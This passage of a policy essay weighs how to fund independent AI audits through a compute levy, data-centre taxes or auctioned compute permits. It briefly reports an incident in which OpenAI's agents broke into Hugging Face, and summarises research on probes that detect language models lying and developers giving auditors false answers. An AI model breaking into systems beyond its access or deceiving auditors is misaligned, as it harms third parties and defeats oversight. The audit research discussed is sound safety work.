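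Electricity is even easier to measure. A one-gigawatt data centre running at full power all year uses 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours, so a levy of a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour would raise $8.76 million. However, a meter reading doesn't show whether the electricity was used to train a new AI model or stream films, and a developer with more efficient chips would pay less for the same training.

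A company couldn't use a technical trick to avoid most of a levy on AI development spending, because that spending includes salaries and data as well as computing. But a company that sells search, advertising and AI has a lot of room to decide which engineers it counts as working on AI.

### Where training ends and use begins

A levy on training operations has to define a training run. Suppose the levy covers only runs of more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer planning a run of 1.8 × 10²⁶ could stop halfway, save the model and call the rest a new run. Neither half would reach the threshold, so the developer would owe nothing. A flat charge on every operation removes the reason to split a run. If the law needs a threshold, the threshold can apply to the total operations that a developer and its sister companies run in a year.

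*Distillation*, which means training one model on the answers of a more capable one, is harder to deal with. The new model can learn much of what the older one does in far fewer operations than the older one took to train. A developer that distils its own model has already paid the levy on the original, but one that distils a rival's model, or a model trained abroad, pays only the small levy on the copy, which may need nearly as much auditing as the original.

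In *reinforcement learning*, a model makes many attempts at a task, a program scores them, and the developer adjusts the model towards the better ones. Making an attempt uses the same kind of computation as answering a customer. A developer that spends 80 units of compute on attempts and 20 on adjusting the model could therefore record the attempts as ordinary use and cut its taxable training compute by four fifths.

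A levy on all chip-hours would not need these definitions. It also suits the work of auditors, who need to examine how a company uses its models as well as how it trained them.

### Computing that nobody sells

A developer may use its most capable model inside the company for months before releasing it. Auditors would want to examine that model, but a levy on sales would not cover its internal use.

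Faivre and Cen consider charging for purchases of computing power instead of tokens. This would reach training that a token tax misses, but a large company could avoid it by building its own data centres. To prevent this, they suggest also charging companies for using their own data centres. The charge would then have to be per unit, such as a cent per chip-hour, because an internal transfer has no market price.

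Another solution is to estimate a price. The Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026) would tax the receipts of data-centre operators, with a minimum for companies that mostly serve themselves. To set the minimum, officials would add up the year's running costs, a profit margin and part of the cost of the buildings and equipment. The operator would pay tax on this sum or on its actual receipts, whichever was larger.

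Suppose a data centre's buildings and chips cost $10 billion, and the rules count a fifth of that each year. Electricity, wages and rent add $1 billion, and a 20 per cent margin brings the total to $3.6 billion. If the operator sells $1 billion of computing to outsiders and uses the rest for its own AI models, it still pays tax on the full $3.6 billion. At 0.05 per cent, the tax is $1.8 million.

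The staff suggest applying the minimum to operators with more than $25 billion of data-centre assets. It would also cover any data centre that provides over half its services to a customer spending at least $2 billion a year on such services. Without that rule, a developer could have a friendly company own the data centre and charge the developer very little. The same method could work for an audit levy, because it uses costs that accountants already record.

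### Other users and other countries

A charge on all chip-hours would also fall on users who need no AI audit, and their work is hard to separate from AI work. Faivre and Cen ask, for instance, whether a search engine's electricity use counts as AI-related if the searches produce training data. One US bill would define an AI data centre as one that uses at least 20 per cent of its capacity for AI, but Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson (2026), in *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment*, point out that the bill gives no method for calculating that share.

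Faivre and Cen suggest using companies' own marketing to decide what the levy covers. If a company advertises an AI product, all its data-centre activity would count. This would be too broad for a supermarket with a chatbot, but it would discourage companies from overstating their use of AI to investors while understating it to the tax office.

Charging a few too many users does little harm if the rate is low. A university laboratory that uses a million chip-hours would owe $10,000 at one cent each. The law could exempt it by giving every user a free allowance of, say, 10 million chip-hours. A company that used 11 million would then owe $10,000 for the extra million. If the law instead charged only users above 10 million, but for all their hours, the first chip-hour over the limit would cost $100,000, and companies would arrange to stay just below it.

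Computing abroad is a more serious gap. Developers can train a model in one country and sell it in another, so a charge on domestic data centres gives them a reason to build elsewhere. The Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff left the treatment of foreign data centres open, although they decided to tax data centres in space. A government could instead charge every large developer that sells in its market for its worldwide compute. This would remove the reason to move computing abroad, but officials would have to check records held in other countries, and two governments might charge for the same chip-hour.

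### Would tokens be a better base?

Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, argue for taxing tokens rather than operations. They worry that automation will reduce wages, the source of most government revenue. Under a 10 per cent token tax, a developer that billed a customer $1 for tokens would owe the government ten cents. The tax would apply only to final consumption, so a chatbot that one business sells to another would be exempt.

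Irwin and colleagues accept that a tax on operations may be easier to audit, but they object that a count of operations contains too little information about how people are using a model, which would make it harder to set different rates for different kinds of model. They also argue that operations are a poor measure of the human work that AI replaces. Suppose a model writes the code for a website in 1,000 tokens, and the model's developer later finds a way to produce the same tokens with half the operations. The code is as valuable as before and replaces as much human work, but the tax on operations would halve, while a tax on tokens would stay the same.

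An audit fund needs only enough money for its auditors and a reasonable way of dividing the bill, so it doesn't have to measure the value of replaced work. The example still shows a problem for such a fund, because a model that runs on half the operations may need just as much auditing. Gordon and Patel similarly argue in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here* that the base of a tax on training compute shrinks as training becomes more efficient.

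The fund could protect its budget by recalculating the rate every year, as New Zealand does for fisheries, but some developers would pay more. Suppose audits cost $200 million, developer A uses 600 units of compute and developer B uses 400. A pays $120 million and B pays $80 million. If A then halves its use through better software, the rate rises. A's bill falls to about $86 million, and B's rises to about $114 million even though B has changed nothing. Splitting half the budget equally among developers and charging the rest by compute would cut B's increase from $34 million to $17 million. The equal fee also reflects that a developer that uses ten times as much compute as another probably doesn't need ten times as many auditors.

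Tokens are a worse base for audit funding. A developer sells no tokens when it uses an unreleased model for its own research. The exemption for business customers is sensible in a tax on consumption, but it would also exclude much of the use that worries auditors, such as a software company running AI agents with access to its servers.

Tokens are also hard to count. The same sentence produces different numbers of tokens depending on the language and on the software that divides it up, and some models generate hidden tokens while they reason. In Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026), Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the think tank American Action Forum, asked how anyone would identify one token.

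Irwin and colleagues propose three ways to check the token count. Cloud providers would first try to verify it from outside the model. If that failed, they would charge the developer for the average number of tokens that such a model uses. As a last resort, the developer would have to give auditors access to the model's internal workings. The first two methods don't yet work reliably, so for now collecting the tax would depend on these audits, which would be in addition to the independent audits it funds.

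A company could also avoid the token tax by running a freely available model on its own chips. Irwin and colleagues suggest finding such companies through an international register of advanced chips. A government with access to that register could charge the levy on the chips instead.

The one clear advantage of a token levy is that it lets a country that buys AI services but has few data centres collect money from the companies selling those services. Greece, for example, could charge for tokens billed to Greek customers wherever the chips were. Chip-hours or spending on computing would be a better base for a levy in a country that hosts the developers or their data centres.

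### What would the audits cost?

Nobody has run an audit programme of this kind, so any budget is partly guesswork. For scale, the UK's AI Security Institute reportedly has about £66 million a year (about $86 million at $1.30 to the pound), and METR's reported funding commitments come to about $71 million over six months. Neither is a budget for audits alone, and METR's commitments may pay for several years of work.

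*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes a recent, very small investigation in which three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices after the company's agents broke into Hugging Face. The researchers had seven questions, agreed in advance, and couldn't query the main model involved. At $500,000 per person per year, their 18 person-days of work would have cost about $40,000. A bigger budget could have paid for more people and time, but it wouldn't have given them access to the model.

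Goyal and colleagues tested how far auditors can make up for limited access with other resources. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to do three audit tasks, and varied each probe's size, how much of the audited model it could see and how many questions it could ask.

- To measure whether a model treated two groups differently, more questions and larger probes helped more than deeper access.
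- To detect a developer that reported a false answer to an auditor's question, access to the model's internal calculations was decisive.
- To detect lies by language models, some internal access was crucial, but going deeper added little. Larger probes continued to help with kinds of lies that weren't in the training data.

These results suggest that a levy could pay for better fairness tests even if developers restrict access, but that money is a poor substitute for access when an auditor suspects manipulation. We can't estimate a budget in dollars from the experiments, because Goyal and colleagues use "compute" to mean the size of the probe. Their largest probe had only 200,000 adjustable numbers, compared with tens of billions in the language models they tested. Real auditors would also have to pay to run the audited model, often thousands of times.

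The next table is an illustrative annual budget for auditing eight developers. All the unit costs are assumptions.

| Item | Assumption | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors | 15 people per developer at $500,000 each, including overheads | $60 million |
| Auditors' own compute | 2 million chip-hours per developer at $2 each | $32 million |
| Secure access | $3 million per developer for protected rooms, computers, vetting and lawyers | $24 million |
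| Back-checks | A fifth of the cost of auditors and compute | $18 million |
| Research on audit methods | A fixed sum | $30 million |
| Administration, appeals and savings | 10% of the rest | $16 million |
| Total | | $180 million |

Fifteen auditors would be two and a half times the size of METR's team at Anthropic. If competing with developers' pay doubled the cost of each auditor, the total would rise to about $260 million.

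The compute budget is the least certain item. Two million chip-hours is about 230 chips running nonstop for a year, far less than a developer uses. Showing that a model can't carry out a week-long cyberattack might take a skilled team many long attempts. If auditors needed ten times as much compute, the total would be about $560 million. The law could require developers to provide the compute for free, as some already do for METR, but those developers might then be able to see what the auditors were testing.

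Even $180 million a year could be too low. The evaluation deal between Anthropic and Accenture works out at $400 million a year or more. Some of that may go towards building a business that can serve other customers, but a fund that spent less than half as much on auditing eight developers could struggle to hire the same experts.

### From a budget to a rate

The proposed AI Assessment Fund would use a rate of 0.05 per cent. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, the four largest US spenders, planned about $725 billion of capital expenditure for 2026, according to a count made after their first-quarter results. Capital expenditure is spending on things that last, such as buildings and chips. The calculation is simple:

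- $725 billion × 0.05% = about $363 million a year
- $200 million ÷ $725 billion = about 0.028%

The companies have since updated their plans. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a post on Fitzgerald's blog Platformonomics, and EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026) both put their combined forecast for 2026 capital spending at $720 billion to $740 billion at the end of October. A rate of 0.05 per cent would therefore raise $360 million to $370 million. The last column of this table divides a $200 million budget in proportion to the midpoint of each company's forecast.

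| Company | Forecast for 2026 | Levy at 0.05% | Share of a $200 million budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | $110 million | $60 million |
| Google | $195–205 billion | $98–103 million | $55 million |
| Meta | $135–145 billion | $68–73 million | $38 million |
| Microsoft | $170 billion | $85 million | $47 million |

This spending covers much more than developing the most capable AI. It includes Amazon's warehouses, ordinary cloud services, and data centres for search and video, and it is spread across many countries. If the levy applied to just a quarter of the $725 billion, raising $200 million would still take a rate of only about 0.11 per cent.

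It also leaves out companies that an audit fund should charge. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing, so they would pay only if their suppliers passed on the cost. Amazon, which mainly supplies computing to others, would owe the most. SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, planned to invest $88.1 billion in 2026, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times. Charging SpaceX 0.05 per cent of that would raise another $44 million.

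Capital expenditure therefore shows that the rate can be tiny, but it is a poor base for the levy. A better base would be developers' annual spending on computing, including rent for other companies' chips and an estimated cost for their own, along the lines of the Senate staff's minimum. If that spending totalled $100 billion across all developers, a rate of 0.2 per cent would raise $200 million. A levy of one cent per chip-hour would raise the same amount if they used 20 billion chip-hours, equivalent to about 2.3 million chips running all year.

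A fixed percentage of investment would also make the fund's income depend on the building boom. Bank of America expects the largest data-centre companies to invest up to $1,163 billion in 2027, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). A levy of 0.05 per cent would raise about $582 million from that. Microsoft cut its 2026 investment forecast by $5 billion because of delays at its suppliers, and a cut of that size would reduce the amount raised by $2.5 million. If the fund instead set the rate to match its budget, as in New Zealand, it could raise $200 million from the 2027 investment with a rate of 0.017 per cent.

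### Would it be a tax on productivity?

Economists have good reasons to dislike taxes on computing. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy* (Brookings Institution), distinguish between taxing AI services that consumers buy and taxing the equipment that produces them. They compare taxing computing resources to taxing steel during the industrial revolution, when steel went into railways and machines, because computing also goes into work that makes a country richer, such as research and manufacturing. Korinek has an unpaid seat on Anthropic's economic advisory council, but the argument follows from a well-known result in tax theory.

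That result comes from the economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees. As the blog post *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* summarises it, governments should avoid taxing goods that businesses use to make other goods, keep production as efficient as possible and redistribute the output afterwards. Suppose a company can do a job with $100 of computing or by another method that costs $105. A 10 per cent tax raises the price of the computing to $110, so the company picks the other method, which wastes $5 of labour and materials. The tax can also accumulate if successive businesses include it in their prices.

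Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* adds that governments tax vices like smoking because they want less of them, but computing isn't a vice. AI helps with medical research, translation and engineering, and Reason thinks discouraging all its uses would do far more harm than good. It also thinks it is too early to rewrite the tax system for mass unemployment that may never come. In *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, Ostertag (2026) expects a compute tax to slow productivity growth and drive investment abroad while doing little to protect workers or the tax base.

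Most of these arguments concern taxes large enough to slow AI down or replace lost income tax, and they are much weaker at low rates. A levy of 0.05 per cent would raise the price of the $100 of computing in the example to $100.05, and the company would keep using it. Only a buyer whose alternative cost between $100 and $100.05 would switch.

A standard approximation shows how quickly the waste shrinks:

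Waste ≈ ½ × price sensitivity × rate² × spending

Price sensitivity is the percentage fall in use when the price rises by 1 per cent. If price sensitivity is 1 and annual spending is $725 billion, a 5 per cent tax wastes roughly $900 million a year, while a 0.05 per cent tax wastes about $90,000. The waste is proportional to the square of the tax rate, so a rate 100 times lower wastes 10,000 times less.

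The approximation ignores other taxes. If those taxes have already made investment too low, even a small additional charge can do more harm than the formula suggests. But US governments also subsidise data centres through sales tax exemptions and faster deductions for equipment, as Ramzanali describes. Where these subsidies have produced too much investment, a small levy would offset a little of the excess.

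Lautz and colleagues at the Tax Foundation, a think tank, show that a tax on receipts can take a large share of profit even at a low rate. A 4 per cent tax takes 40 per cent of the profit of a company that keeps $10 of every $100 it receives, and 200 per cent if it keeps only $2. At 0.05 per cent, the same companies would lose 0.5 per cent and 2.5 per cent of their profit. A business with thin margins would notice that loss but would not be ruined by it.

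They also modelled a bill that would make companies deduct the cost of AI data centres more slowly. It would raise $29.9 billion over ten years and reduce the long-run size of the US economy by less than 0.05 per cent. The smaller economy would yield less income and payroll tax, which would reduce the government's gain to $18.2 billion. An audit levy would raise about a fifteenth as much as the bill, $2 billion over ten years, and would work differently. The bill's figures therefore can't be applied to it directly, but they suggest that a levy could also reduce revenue from other taxes.

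Companies are unlikely to move abroad because of the levy alone. A one-off charge of 0.05 per cent on a $10 billion data centre would be $5 million. If the data centre used one gigawatt, paying a tenth of a cent more per kilowatt-hour for electricity would cost $8.76 million every year.

Measuring computing can be expensive even when the levy rate is low. If 50 companies each spent $1 million a year counting chip-hours and filing returns, the $50 million total would equal a quarter of a $200 million levy. This is another reason to use existing bills and accounts and to exempt small users.

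A low rate might not stay low, because a government with a working system for charging for computing could raise it to fill a budget gap or slow down AI. A legal maximum would reassure companies, but it would have to leave room for audit costs to rise to avoid the problem created by the ceiling on US fishing fees.

The audits could affect productivity more than the levy would. Suppose an AI product earns $10 billion a year and an audit delays its release by two weeks. The developer would lose or postpone about $385 million of sales, which is more than the whole industry would pay in a year at 0.05 per cent. The levy's rate therefore matters less for productivity than whether auditors can hold up a release, and for how long.

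## Would auctioning compute permits work better than a levy?

A low levy would pay for audits more reliably than an auction of compute permits. An auction could raise far more money, but only by making compute scarce, and it might raise nothing in a year when developers wanted less compute than the government allowed. Permits make sense mainly for a government that wants to limit compute anyway. (Dollars in this section are US dollars.)

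### From a cap to a fine

Suppose developers use 20 billion chip-hours a year and a government wants to limit them to 15 billion. An auction scheme would have six steps.

1. **Set the cap.** The government announces a cap of 15 billion chip-hours for the year.
2. **Define the permit.** In this example one permit covers 100 million chip-hours, so there are 150 of them. Real permits would be smaller, to suit smaller users. The rules also have to say whether a permit covers training, use or both, and whether it expires at the end of the year.
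3. **Sell.** Companies submit bids, and the auctioneer sells to the highest bidders until the permits run out. Under a common rule, every winner pays the highest losing bid. With two permits and bids of $70 million, $60 million and $50 million, the top two bidders would each pay $50 million.
4. **Allow trade.** A developer that cancels a training run can sell its spare permits to a rival.
5. **Check use against holdings.** At the end of the year, each developer hands in permits for the compute it used. One that used 3.2 billion chip-hours and holds 30 permits is two short.
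6. **Penalise the excess.** The fine for each missing permit has to be more than the permit price divided by the chance of detection. If permits cost $50 million and inspectors catch one cheat in four, the fine must exceed $200 million.

A permit has a price only if the cap *binds*, meaning developers want more compute than it allows. If they want 14 billion chip-hours and the cap is 15 billion, there are enough permits for everyone, so nobody has to outbid others.

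The last two steps are harder under a binding cap than under a low levy because developers can save more by cheating. A developer that hides 100 million chip-hours saves $50 million if permits cost 50 cents per chip-hour, but $2 million if the levy is two cents. Fines may not be the only sanction. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that access to the latest chips could depend on taking part in an oversight scheme.

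### What would happen to the money?

Tradable permits are unusual outside environmental and natural-resource law. *Regulatory Trading* (Weisbach, 2023) lists a few exceptions, including taxi licences, airport landing slots and liquor licences, and says governments have adopted few, if any, of the other proposals for such permits. Three recent proposals would extend permits to AI, but only one would spend the proceeds on audits.

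Joel Christoph, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, proposes auctioning compute permits in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (February 2026). A regulator would decide which training runs are high-stakes and cap the compute for them. Independent evaluations would determine how many permits a developer needed for each unit of compute. Christoph would spend the auction revenue on audit capacity, evaluation facilities and safety-related public goods in countries that lack them. The same revenue could also pay for auditing the leading developers, which his plan doesn't quite cover because most of them are in countries that already have some capacity.

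The most ambitious of the three is AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a detailed scenario in which the US and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. Thomas Larsen and his five co-authors describe it as a recommendation rather than a prediction. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who discussed it with co-author Daniel Kokotajlo, report that the authors see a 5 to 20 per cent chance of anything like it happening. In the scenario, countries cap their production of compute and robots, auction permits and let companies trade them. The money goes to the public as a "Citizen's Dividend", because most people lose their jobs.

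*Plan A by AI 2040*, a sympathetic critique on the forum LessWrong, gives the dividend as $45,000 in 2032. Paying that to each of about 340 million Americans would cost roughly $15 trillion a year. Robot permits in the scenario cost around $200,000 each, so selling 1,000 of them would cover a $200 million audit budget. Paying for auditors would be trivial in such a world, as long as the money was set aside.

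Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, consider these permits equivalent to a tax on compute and robots combined with a basic income. They see one practical advantage in the permits, which are harder to evade than an ordinary tax because companies must pay before they build. A levy could have the same advantage if companies had to pay it when they install chips.

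Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, would raise no money from permits at all. They want to make AI more energy-efficient and to help smaller companies, so they would limit the electricity used for *inference*, the running of finished models for customers, and leave training alone. The government would give allowances away by this formula:

Allowances = output × benchmark × assistance factor

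Output is the number of operations a company performs, the benchmark is the power an efficient company needs per operation, and the assistance factor is normally 1. Suppose the benchmark is one kilowatt per unit of computing and two companies each perform 1,000 units. Each gets allowances for 1,000 kilowatts. If one needs only 800, it can sell the other 200 to its less efficient rival.

The formula doesn't fix a total number of allowances, though Bornstein and Bedi call the scheme a cap. A company that doubles its output eventually gets twice the allowances. The scheme therefore limits the power used per operation more than the amount of AI, unless the government keeps lowering the benchmark or the assistance factor.

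They also give a proof that cap-and-trade reduces computing. They assume that more operations improve a model with diminishing returns, and that each operation costs *a*. Without permits, a company chooses this number of operations:

x = (k ÷ a)^(1/(k+1))

The constant *k* describes how quickly the returns diminish. If permits cost *b* per operation, the company chooses:

x = (k ÷ (a + b))^(1/(k+1))

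With k = 1 and a = 0.01, the company uses 10 units of compute. A permit price of 0.03 cuts this to 5. But the proof assumes that the permit price is above zero, and therefore that permits are scarce.

The second formula doesn't include the size of the company's free allocation. A company with spare permits gives up the sale price whenever it uses one, so it economises as much as a company that had to buy them. In this model, free allocation therefore affects who gets the money but not how much a company computes. But the proof treats the allocation as fixed. If more computing this year brought more free permits later, companies would have less reason to economise.

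Bornstein and Bedi defend giving permits away free by arguing that companies would otherwise move abroad, which they call "AI leakage". This is a serious objection to expensive permits. At $50 million for 100 million chip-hours, a permit adds 50 cents, or 25 per cent, to a chip-hour that might cost $2, while a two-cent levy adds 1 per cent.

| Proposal | What permits limit | How companies get them | Who gets the money |
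|---|---|---|---|
| Christoph | Compute for high-stakes training runs | Auction | Audit capacity and other public goods in countries that lack them |
| AI Futures Project | Production of compute and robots | Auction | Citizens |
| Bornstein and Bedi | Power for running AI models | Free, by formula | Companies with permits to spare |

### A year of strong demand and a year of weak demand

A simple model shows how differently the two charges behave. Let Q be the number of units of compute that developers use, at 100 million chip-hours a unit. Let P be the most they would pay for the right to use one more unit, in millions of dollars, on top of the ordinary cost of the chips. In a year of strong demand:

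P = 200 − Q

If the right to use compute is free, developers use 200 units. If the government sells only 150 permits, the price is $50 million each (200 − 150 = 50), and the sale raises 150 × $50 million = $7.5 billion.

Now suppose that demand weakens, perhaps because developers have found more efficient methods or investors have lost patience:

P = 140 − Q

Developers want only 140 units even when permits are free. The cap of 150 no longer limits them, so the permit price and the auction revenue are both zero.

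A levy of $2 million per unit, or two cents per chip-hour, works in both years. Developers use 198 units and pay $396 million when demand is strong, and use 138 units and pay $276 million when it is weak.

| | Strong demand | Weak demand |
|---|---|---|
| Auction of 150 permits | 150 units at $50 million: $7.5 billion | 140 units at zero: nothing |
| The same auction with a reserve price of $2 million | 150 units at $50 million: $7.5 billion | 138 units at $2 million: $276 million |
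| Levy of $2 million per unit | 198 units: $396 million | 138 units: $276 million |
| Levy adjusted to raise $200 million | About $1.01 million per unit | About $1.44 million per unit |

A reserve price of $2 million gives the auction the same minimum revenue as the levy. The cap on permits matters only when demand is strong. When demand is weak, anyone can buy as many permits as they want at $2 million each, so buyers pay the same as they would under the levy.

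Neither a levy nor an auction guarantees a particular budget. If demand fell further, to P = 80 − Q, the levy and the auction with a reserve price would each raise $156 million. A government that wanted $200 million could raise the levy to about $2.6 million per unit, as New Zealand adjusts its fishing levies. It could also raise the reserve price, but then it would be setting what amounts to a levy every year while also running an auction.

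Letting developers save unused permits for later could reduce the fall in auction revenue when demand is weak, because developers who expect a shortage might buy permits they don't need yet. But the price would then depend on their forecasts of AI demand and future government policy, so the revenue would be an unreliable way to pay auditors.

The cap brings in extra revenue in the strong year, but it also stops developers from using 50 units that they value at between zero and $50 million each, a loss of ½ × 50 × $50 million = $1.25 billion. The equivalent loss from the levy is about $2 million. Restricting compute as much as the cap does just to pay for $200 million of audits would be absurd, but it could be worthwhile if the last 50 units did more than $1.25 billion of harm.

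### When is a cap better than a price?

A government that wants to restrain compute can use either a high levy or a cap on auctioned permits. If it knew demand in advance, the choice wouldn't matter. With strong demand, for example, a levy of $50 million per unit and a cap of 150 units both lead developers to use 150 units and pay $7.5 billion. The choice matters when the government has to set the levy or the cap before it knows how much compute companies will want.

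The economist Martin Weitzman analysed this problem in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974). His answer depends on how quickly harm rises as companies do more of the activity that causes it. Suppose that strong and weak demand are equally likely, and that every unit of compute does $50 million of harm to other people. Developers should then use 150 units when demand is strong and 90 when it is weak, because at those levels another unit is worth as much as the harm it does.

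A levy of $50 million achieves this in both years, but no fixed cap can. The best cap, 120 units, blocks 30 worthwhile units in the strong year and allows 30 harmful ones in the weak year. Each mistake costs $450 million (½ × 30 × $30 million).

Now suppose the first 120 units do no harm, but anything beyond them could cause a catastrophe. A cap of 120 is right in both years. A levy would have to be $80 million per unit to keep developers from exceeding 120 in a strong year. If demand were weak, the same levy would cut use to 60 units, and developers would forgo 60 harmless units worth $3 billion.

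With straight-line demand and harm, Weitzman's result is:

Advantage of the levy = variance of demand × (slope of demand − slope of harm) ÷ (2 × slope of demand²)

The slope of demand, which is 1 here, is how much less developers would pay for each further unit. The slope of harm is how much more damage each unit does than the one before. Demand is 30 above or below its average, so its variance is 900. If every unit is equally harmful, the slope of harm is zero and the levy's advantage is 900 × 1 ÷ 2 = 450, the same $450 million as before. If each unit did $2 million more harm than the last, the levy's advantage would be −450, meaning the cap would be better by $450 million.

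AI probably causes harms of both kinds. Fraud committed with chatbots may grow roughly in line with use, which favours a levy. People who fear that AI systems will soon improve themselves out of human control expect something closer to a sudden jump in harm, which favours a cap. A cap is also more attractive if demand for compute rises along with its danger. For example, a new training method could make compute both more profitable and more dangerous, and under a levy developers would then use more of it.

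One weakness of the cliff argument is that compute is only a rough guide to danger. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that such an imperfect proxy shouldn't determine when a risky activity may go ahead. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) proposes using compute to identify models that need closer scrutiny, with regulators updating the thresholds and combining them with other measures. Both papers discuss limits for individual models, but an industry-wide cap has the same problem. If better software lets developers reach a dangerous capability with half the compute, a cap set for the older software will be twice as high as it should be.

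Weitzman's argument helps a government that has already decided to limit compute choose how to do so. It has little bearing on a levy of two cents per chip-hour, which is too low to restrain anyone.

### Choosing the number

A mistake in the cap changes revenue much more than a mistake in a low levy. In the strong year, a cap 10 per cent higher would allow 165 units, cut the price from $50 million to $35 million a unit and reduce revenue by about $1.7 billion. A levy 10 per cent higher would raise about 10 per cent more. The EU's carbon market, which Christoph takes as his model, began by issuing too many permits, and the price crashed. Regulators later tightened the cap, and he reports that emissions covered by the market have fallen by roughly 47 per cent. Auditors who depended on the early sales might have gone out of business before the cap was tightened.

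A cap for AI would have to anticipate growth as well. In AI Futures Project's scenario, a country may at most quadruple its production of compute and robots each year. Starting from 100 units, the cap would be 400 after one year and 1,600 after two. Permits would cost nothing if demand tripled each year, to 300 and then 900, but could become very expensive if demand grew fivefold, to 500 and then 2,500. Companies know their plans better than officials do, and any company that wants cheap permits has a reason to exaggerate its compute needs when officials are setting the cap.

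An international cap also has to be divided among countries. *Plan A by AI 2040* expects this to be the hardest part of the deal to negotiate. A per-person limit would reduce China's lead over the US in robots, while the US would object to a limit based on what each country already has. The plan also predicts that Democrats would want a strict robot cap to protect jobs and Republicans would want a loose one to create wealth.

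A permit system also has to define which chips it covers. According to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the scenario would at first exempt consumer hardware. If production of consumer chips looked likely to reach about twice its present level, governments might have to require permits for them, redesign them so that they couldn't train AI, or both. A levy also has to define which chips it covers, but mistakenly omitting some would lose a little revenue, whereas leaving chips outside a binding cap could defeat the cap's purpose.

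Companies that have paid for permits also have an interest in keeping them scarce. Owners of taxi licences have often opposed new ones for this reason. Permits that expire every year reduce the problem, since nobody has a long-term investment to protect.

### Rich buyers and few bidders

A rich developer could buy permits just to keep them from its rivals. Suppose demand is strong and one developer buys 30 of the 150 permits without intending to use them. Only 120 remain for use, so the price rises from $50 million to $80 million. The unused permits cost the developer $2.4 billion, and it also pays $30 million more for every permit it does use. That might be worth paying for a year's lead over a rival in a market worth hundreds of billions. A donor who wanted slower AI development could do the same, as environmentalists have done with carbon permits. A levy doesn't allow this, because one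 developer's payments don't reduce how much compute others may use.

Governments can limit how much each bidder may buy. RGGI, the carbon market of the eastern US states, doesn't let anyone bid for more than 25 per cent of the allowances in an auction. But if five similar developers each needed 30 of the 150 permits, this rule would still let each of them buy seven extra. It would also stop a developer that needed 40 per cent from buying enough. Expiry dates discourage hoarding by making unused permits worthless at the end of the year, but Bornstein and Bedi's scheme lets holders save permits, which makes hoarding easier.

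Collusion is a bigger danger to revenue. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* observes that only a few companies can carry out the largest training runs, and only once or twice a year. An auction of permits for those runs might have two or three bidders, like the Faroese sale of cod quota.

Suppose the five similar developers would normally buy 30 permits each at $50 million per permit, and the reserve price is $2 million. If each asks for only 29, total demand falls to 145, some permits go unsold, and the price drops to the reserve. Each developer gives up one permit that it values at a little over $50 million and saves more than $1.4 billion. The government gets $290 million instead of $7.5 billion.

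The developers might not need to talk to each other to keep the price down. Any developer that asked for more than the five spare permits would create a shortage and raise the price of every permit it bought, so each has a reason to keep its bid low. The authorities would also find collusion hard to prove, because some developers have publicly urged one another to slow down for safety, and companies that did slow down would need fewer permits and bid less for them.

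With the reserve price, even this collusive auction would raise enough for a $200 million audit fund. A government could also attract more bidders by requiring permits for all large-scale computing. But it would then be rationing compute for film studios and weather forecasters in order to limit AI.

### Would permits keep newcomers out?

Bornstein and Bedi argue that tradable permits would help small companies, which could earn money by selling the allowances they saved through efficiency. This benefit depends on free allocation and on how the government measures output. They mention a two-year rolling average, which the EU uses in its carbon market. A company that launched this year would have little or no past output to count. *Grandfathering*, which allocates allowances based on past emissions, would favour established companies even more if governments applied it to compute.

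Newcomers have to pay for permits at an auction like everyone else. A start-up that needs 10 million chip-hours would spend about $20 million on computing at $2 an hour. A permit price of 50 cents per chip-hour would add $5 million, whereas a two-cent levy would add $200,000. The start-up might also have to raise the money before it had any customers. If it missed the auction, it would have to buy permits from a competitor with little reason to sell.

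The government could set aside some permits for new companies or exempt small users. An exemption works much the same way under a levy, but it is worth more when permits are expensive, so large developers would have more reason to split their work among nominally separate companies.

The audits may deter small companies too. Brundage and colleagues warn that start-ups that can't handle even a basic audit might decide not to launch a product. They also worry that if the rules require too many audits, auditors will do them poorly. A scheme that made every permit holder undergo an audit could therefore harm both newcomers and the quality of auditing. A government can separate the duty to pay from the duty to be audited, for example by charging all large users of compute but auditing only those that develop the most capable systems.

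### When the audit changes the bill

In most of the schemes discussed so far, an audit doesn't affect what a developer pays for compute. Christoph's proposal is different because it weights permits by risk:

Permits needed = compute used × risk multiplier

He doesn't suggest particular multipliers, so the following numbers are illustrative. A developer wants to use 40 units of compute, and permits cost $50 million each. If an evaluation leads to a multiplier of 1, the developer needs 40 permits, which cost $2 billion. If the multiplier is 1.5, it needs 60, which cost $3 billion. The evaluator's judgment can therefore change the developer's costs by $1 billion.

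The lower multiplier could do a lot of good. The developer would save $700 million overall if it could earn that multiplier by spending $300 million on better security. Christoph wants safety to be an investment that reduces a company's costs, rather than a claim in its publicity. But the developer would have the same financial reason to spend $300 million influencing the evaluator.

A developer could influence an evaluator without offering a bribe. It could hire the evaluator's former colleagues to prepare its case, dispute every unfavourable test, fund research that supports a lenient method, or hint at well-paid jobs for evaluators it considers reasonable. If a fund appoints and pays the evaluator, the developer can't threaten to withhold the fee, but it can still do all of these things.

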